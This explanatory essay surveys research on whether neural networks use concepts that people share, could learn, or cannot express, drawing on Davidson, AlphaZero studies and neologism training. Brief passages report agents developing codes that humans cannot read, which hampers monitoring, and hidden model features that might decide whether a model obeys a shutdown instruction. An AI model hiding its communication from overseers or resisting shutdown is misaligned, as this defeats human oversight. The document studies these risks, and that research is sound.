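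People's own concepts differ, which limits how precisely a human label can describe a network's representation. If only about six in ten people agree on which of three things is the odd one out, a network that gives another answer isn't necessarily wrong. Its answers may be as close to some people's as those people's answers are to other people's. But some differences between networks and people go beyond human disagreement. People can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a robin or a seal, but a network that classifies an empty cage as an animal differs from all of them.

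### Do eyes or newer models help?

If models lack human concepts because they were trained only on text, adding images should help, especially with concepts that depend on sight. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In each pair, only the first model was trained on images as well as text. The newer models improved most on scales that people's ratings link with vision, such as how easy a word is to picture. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

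The models in each pair also differ in other ways that the companies haven't published, and images can't explain all of the difference in their ratings. People's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision, yet on taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement among people by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. GPT-4 has never tasted anything, so better use of text is the more likely explanation. Being able to process images also doesn't ensure that a model's ratings for vision match people's. Before Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings, it could already process images, but its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated with people's own ratings at −0.08.

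How closely vision models match people seems to depend heavily on the amount and kind of training data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that models trained on images with text, and one trained on a very large image collection, generally matched people's odd-one-out choices best. These models made almost no mistakes on questions where people's answers were very consistent, while models trained only on ImageNet made many. The ranking of the models still varied by concept. According to Xinhua (2025), models that could process images were also more consistent with human choices in the study by Du and colleagues. Mahner and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned to match images with text, relied less on appearance than the other networks did, though still more than people.

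Newer models are not necessarily closer to people. On Muttenthaler and colleagues' questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models before training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the same kind of models after training. Among the language models that Shani and colleagues tested, size mattered less than the type of model. Their method needs access to a model's vectors, so they could not include models like GPT-5 and Claude.

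*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. People tend to mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The 21 models tested, including some of the most advanced, differed from people by a large and consistent margin. Yet the researchers used sparse autoencoders to search Google's Gemma models and found features related to the senses, inner states and social life. So at least in Gemma, the gap isn't due to a lack of such features. A researcher could reasonably label one of them "bodily sensation" and then might be surprised by how seldom the model uses it for a word like "justice".

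## Could a network use concepts that people cannot express?

The VGG-16 property that people labelled "animal" also scores high for cages and mesh. No single word fits it, but a sentence describes it reasonably well. A network might also have inexpressible concepts, distinctions it represents and uses that no human concept captures.

Discussions of this possibility often conflate three situations. In the first, people can recognize a distinction but lack a word for it. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers also see the difference, but need an adjective to describe it. In the second, people lack the concept but could learn it. A beginner looking at a chess position doesn't see the weaknesses that a grandmaster sees, and hearing their names would not help much, but years of practice would. The third and most troubling situation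 is a distinction that no person could grasp with any amount of teaching. A feature that researchers can't label could be any of these, or it may not correspond to a coherent concept at all.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson argued against the idea that some concepts might be wholly inaccessible to us. Many writers had held that cultures or historical periods organise experience through different conceptual schemes, and that two schemes could have too little in common for anyone to translate between them. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had made a similar claim about Hopi and English, but Davidson remarked that Whorf used English to explain what the Hopi sentences meant.

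Davidson assumed that two groups have different schemes only if nobody can translate one group's language into the other's. He asked what could show that an activity was a language if we could translate none of it. One answer is that the speakers use it to organise the world. But organising the world means arranging the things in it, and to say that the speakers arrange things differently from us, we would have to pick out some of the same things, such as rabbits or rivers, and could then translate some of what they say about them. Another answer is that their sentences fit the facts. Davidson thought this just means that the sentences are true, so an alien scheme would be a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable.

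He replied that we do not understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he held that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence, a result such as

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. If we could not translate any of a language's sentences, we would have no idea what it would be for them to be true.

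One might try to construct an example of an untranslatable language in steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the small differences add up so that we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we could tell that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian.

Davidson treated partial failure of translation differently. Suppose someone sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" for both kinds of boat. An interpreter relies on charity to decide between these explanations, and Davidson thought there was no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. He did not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thought that claim made no more sense than the claim that people have different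 schemes.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes what exists depend on what we can understand. Some people can never understand Gödel's theorem, and we can imagine a world where everyone is like that. If a philosopher in that world used the same argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their concepts, he would be wrong. This is a strong objection to the claim that there *could not be* a language beyond our reach, but it doesn't show how we could recognise one.

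### What access to the mechanism adds

Davidson's interpreter can use only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. A researcher can also see that some inputs score high along a direction in a network and others score low, and that changing the score changes the output. She can establish both before she knows what the high-scoring inputs have in common. She can therefore identify a distinction that she can't translate, without having to recognise a language first.

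She has not yet shown that the distinction is a concept. The stomach responds differently to sugar and cellulose, but nobody thinks it has a concept of either. Davidson could say that a direction with no translation sorts inputs without representing them *as* anything. Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong. We can tell when a model misreads "waltzes" as a verb, but we don't know what would count as a mistake for an unknown distinction.

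However, networks are much less foreign than Davidson's imaginary speakers. A chatbot writes English, and an image classifier sorts photographs that we can look at too. M. Beatrice Fazi suggests that a language model forms a self-contained world. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson (2025) uses Davidson's argument against her, replying that the model's words are about the same world that we talk about. If so, translation is unlikely to fail completely. A network is more likely to have some distinctions that we can't translate among many that we can, and Davidson's argument is much weaker against that possibility.

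### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever give the example of a community where people have started to die younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a factor that links certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that we would not know what sort of thing to look for.

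In this example, we could detect some errors without a translation, because the system's task provides a standard for judging its reports. If the factor normally predicts early deaths, and the system reports it in a village where everyone lives to 90, we have some reason to think the system is wrong. The test is rough, since the factor might be present and something else might be protecting the village.

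Cappelen and Dever reply to Quine and Davidson that an interpreter may see that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of her own categories match. This reply is convincing for the lifespan example. They also reply that an AI may have no beliefs or desires to interpret, but that could equally support the conclusion that its outputs have no content.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a stranger case, in which we don't even know what kind of content to expect. An AI that makes maps can change its own conventions. It gradually mixes spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout and uses symbols that make sense only in relation to all the others. Eventually, we might not recognise the result as a map. Davidson's question is much harder to answer here because we no longer know what the symbols are for. Cappelen and Dever call their discussion exploratory and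 claim only that AI systems *could* have alien content.

They suggest two ways of coping with it, the first of which is to find something in our language that plays a similar role. For example, on one philosophical view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, whereas "I am in pain" can be true or false. The two have different kinds of content, but someone who treated one as the other would usually still respond sensibly.

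The other option is to adopt the alien content ourselves by introducing a word for it. We could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". That is easy, but we would learn nothing about the feature. Cappelen and Dever would like "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, much as people who can't tell elms from beeches can still use "elm" to mean elms by relying on experts. They are unsure whether anyone can defer to an AI in this way. Even if we can, we might have the word without understanding the feature, just as I can learn from a botanist that the tree outside is an elm and still be unable to find another one.

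### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer the most systematic account of inexpressible concepts, which they call xeno-representations. They let M be the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are what remains:

X = M \ H

The definition does not guarantee that X contains anything. It also leaves open what counts as adequate, and whether H should include concepts that people could learn but haven't yet. The paper excludes new combinations of familiar ideas. A mermaid, for example, is not a xeno-representation, because anyone who knows about people and fish can understand the idea.

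Pierucci and colleagues then argue that a model has far more possible internal distinctions than people could ever describe. They treat a property of a layer as the set of activation vectors that have it. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all descriptions and the sets they describe. If the layer has infinitely many possible vectors, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that no list can include every set of them. Given any such list, one can take an infinite sequence of different vectors and build a new set that includes the first vector exactly when the first set on the list leaves it out, the second exactly when the second set leaves it out, and so on. The new set differs from every set on the list, so no description picks it out.

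The mathematics is correct, but it has very little bearing on trained networks. What a network computes depends on its design and a finite list of weights, each stored with a finite number of digits, so these give a finite description of every distinction the network makes. The paper's example of a describable property is the set of states in which activation along a direction associated with refusing requests exceeds some threshold. We can describe a threshold on any other direction in the same way, even if nobody knows what the direction represents.

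The gap between possible and usable properties is clearer in a small network. Suppose a layer has three units, each either on or off. It has 8 possible states and 2⁸ = 256 possible properties, one for each set of states. A unit in the next layer that adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold can detect only 104 of these properties. It can't, for example, detect that an odd number of units are on. With four units in the first layer, there are 65,536 properties, and such a unit can detect 1,882 of them.

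A realistic layer with 4,096 units, each storing a 16-bit number, has 2^65,536 possible states, and those states have 2^(2^65,536) possible properties. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has only 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings of those weights. Even if each setting used billions of properties, all the settings together would use only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. So the number of possible properties is no reason to think that a network uses any that people cannot describe.

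Pierucci and colleagues accept that real networks have finitely many states, that one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, and that the difficulty then lies in the length of the description. They also say that it's an empirical question whether trained models use representations outside the human range. The remaining claim, that some useful distinctions may have no description short enough for a person to work with, is plausible but doesn't follow from Cantor's theorem.

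The length of a description is a poor measure of whether people can understand a concept. We may have a short formula for a threshold and still have no idea what the network detects. Most people can recognise a friend's face, which they learned by seeing it, but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. So people might be able to learn a distinction from examples even if describing it would take a million words.

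### Finding a representation before interpreting it

The practical part of the proposal does not depend on the counting argument. Pierucci and colleagues consider a representation identified if a researcher can specify how to find it, reproduce its pattern of activation and change it with stable effects, even if she can't interpret it.

The paper proposes three requirements for a candidate xeno-representation: researchers must be able to find the structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts, changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to label it must give poor or inconsistent results while the structure remains stable. The paper recommends comparing each intervention with an equally large change in a random direction, since any big enough disturbance will alter the output. It also warns that setting activations to zero does not necessarily remove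 a representation. Researchers should choose the outcome they want to measure on one set of data and test it on another, because searching through thousands of structures and outcomes will turn up some striking coincidences.

The first two requirements are good tests for any feature. The third is much weaker evidence, because labels can fail for other reasons. A feature may respond to two unrelated things, as with the unit for court cases and ingredients, or the labelling model may have missed a simple pattern. To rule out these explanations, researchers would at least need to show that people can't learn to predict the feature from examples, though people might still have learned from better examples.

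The xeno-representations in the paper are all hypothetical. One is a feature that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain spelling pattern. The paper acknowledges that people could describe this feature completely, so it lacks only a word. Another feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. "Something that overturns an expectation" seems a reasonable first label, though the feature might respond to something more specific. The paper also considers what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two activation vectors have a midpoint, so the existence of this one is not evidence that the model has a concept there, and the paper says that the midpoint matters only if the model uses it.

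The absence of inexpressible concepts from published work is weak evidence that networks have none. Researchers find familiar concepts largely because they look for them, and even methods that don't start from labels usually count as successful when people can label the results. The absence isn't evidence that networks do have such concepts, either. The paper presents its method as a framework for experiments, not as a finished procedure for discovery.

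Pierucci and colleagues suggest that concepts people cannot express may be more likely in AI agents that learn to cooperate with each other. In earlier experiments they cite, agents trained together developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another, models that had learned to communicate in English drifted away from ordinary usage when their reward depended only on the task. These experiments do not show that the agents had concepts people lack, because an unreadable code can have ordinary content, just as "turn left" means the same thing when written in a cipher. They do show that readable messages may become unreadable, which is a problem for anyone monitoring the agents.

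### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Some evidence suggests that people can learn concepts a machine found first. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that were new to people but that they might be able to learn.

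When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores several ways in which the game could continue. The researchers compared its preferred line of play with a worse one from the same position. They looked for a direction v along which the activations scored at least as high at each step of the preferred line:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activation vectors at the same step of the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the method favours those with few non-zero entries.

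The researchers then applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose the same moves as the stronger version in other positions that illustrated the concept. To test whether the concept was new, they tried to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in games between people. They kept the concepts that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games.

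Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports that each had won a world championship title in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then studied the moves that AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, having learned from the moves without a name for any of the concepts.

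This is the best evidence so far that some concepts can be new to people and still learnable. But four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and they may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The study also can't measure how much of what AlphaZero represents is impossible for people to learn, because the researchers discarded concepts that the weaker program failed to learn. Some of those may be concepts that no person could learn, while others may just have needed better examples.

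The choice of players matters too. Hewitt and colleagues note that people learn best when new material is just beyond what they already know, and world-class players are closest to AlphaZero's level. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, but this would show that the player needed more preparation, not that people could not understand the concepts.

### Teaching a model a new word

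Hewitt and colleagues think people and models need new words to communicate. They accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to combine. Someone who had to explain what a house is every time would have trouble talking about houseboats and courthouses. They also think new words would help keep people from assuming too much about a feature. If researchers call a feature "sentiment", readers will assume it works like human sentiment. With a made-up word, readers would be more aware that they still have to find out what it means.

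Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, so prompts that don't contain the word work exactly as before. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts the vector to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the first experiment, researchers used 700 instructions to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a new word to replace "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". In the test, Gemma met the length requirements much more often with the new word than with "ensure", which never worked. One of the longer answers, a tiramisu recipe, reached the required length partly by warning against both too much and too little mascarpone, so the new word had made the answer longer but not obviously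 better.

Another new word was meant to elicit varied answers. In the test, Gemma repeatedly tried to guess a hidden whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance of finding the number within 10 guesses. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 attempts, close to the two in nine expected from guessing only those numbers. The new word made its guesses more varied and greatly improved its chances.

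These two experiments taught the model concepts that people already had. In a third, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma rate its own answers from 1 to 5, then trained a word on pairs of its highest- and lowest-rated answers, so that the word would capture what Gemma treats as a good answer. Asking for "extremely" good answers in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8, and asking for "extremely not" good ones produced 3.2. The word therefore worked with "not", even though the training had not included "not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. This reveals something about Gemma, but anyone can understand a preference for effusive recipes over refusals.

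In a follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the same researchers and a colleague trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked models to explain them. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Some explanations passed this test although they made little sense to people. For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that called for very short answers, and asking it for a "lack" answer made its answers shorter.

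So an explanation can work for a model and still mislead a human reader, much as the two halves of a natural language autoencoder can develop a private code. The follow-up tests whether the model can use its own explanation. Testing whether people can use it would require giving them the explanation and asking them to predict the model's behavior in new cases. The researchers in these experiments also chose concepts that they could already describe. Nobody has yet used a new word to teach people a concept from a language model that they could not previously express.

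### Learned by all and learnable by all

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different systems will learn many of the same concepts. Even if the hypothesis is false, interpretability can succeed as long as people could learn the concepts a network uses, including those they would never have come up with. In the AlphaZero study, for example, the grandmasters learned from positions that illustrated concepts apparently absent from human games.

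Pierucci and colleagues point out that even when different networks use the same concepts, people may not be able to understand them. The table gives examples, and those in the last column are hypothetical.

| | People could learn it | People could not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all capable systems learn it | Temperature | A pattern that helps every large model predict text but involves too many factors for a person to follow |
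| Only some systems learn it | A chess concept from AlphaZero | A complicated pattern that one network picked up by accident |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts in the last column that also matter to what the model computes. They think interpretability depends on there being few or none, an assumption they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and leave it to others to define the class of systems.

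They compare the strong form to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a language model's computation. For a model with 10 billion weights, this takes roughly 10 billion multiplications for each fragment of text. At ten seconds per multiplication, the person would need more than 3,000 years to produce one fragment, and would probably understand no more about the model at the end.

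The weak form may also be too weak for safety research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one could measure "most" by the share of variance that people can explain. A distinction that rarely affects a model's behaviour contributes little to the total variance, so people could understand 99 per cent of the behaviour by this measure and still miss the distinction that determines whether the model obeys an instruction to shut down.

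Networks are probably more likely to learn alien concepts in some areas than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a speculative essay, argues that once an AI can reliably recognise dogs or chairs, further progress is unlikely to make its concepts of them stranger, because there may be no better way to recognise such things than by the features people use. It predicts that new concepts will arise mainly in physics, mathematics and specialised fields, where people also keep replacing their concepts with better ones. The essay compares our position to that of people in the year 500 hearing a modern physicist explain electronics. They would have found it very hard to follow, but students now learn the basics in a few years, after about a decade of school mathematics.
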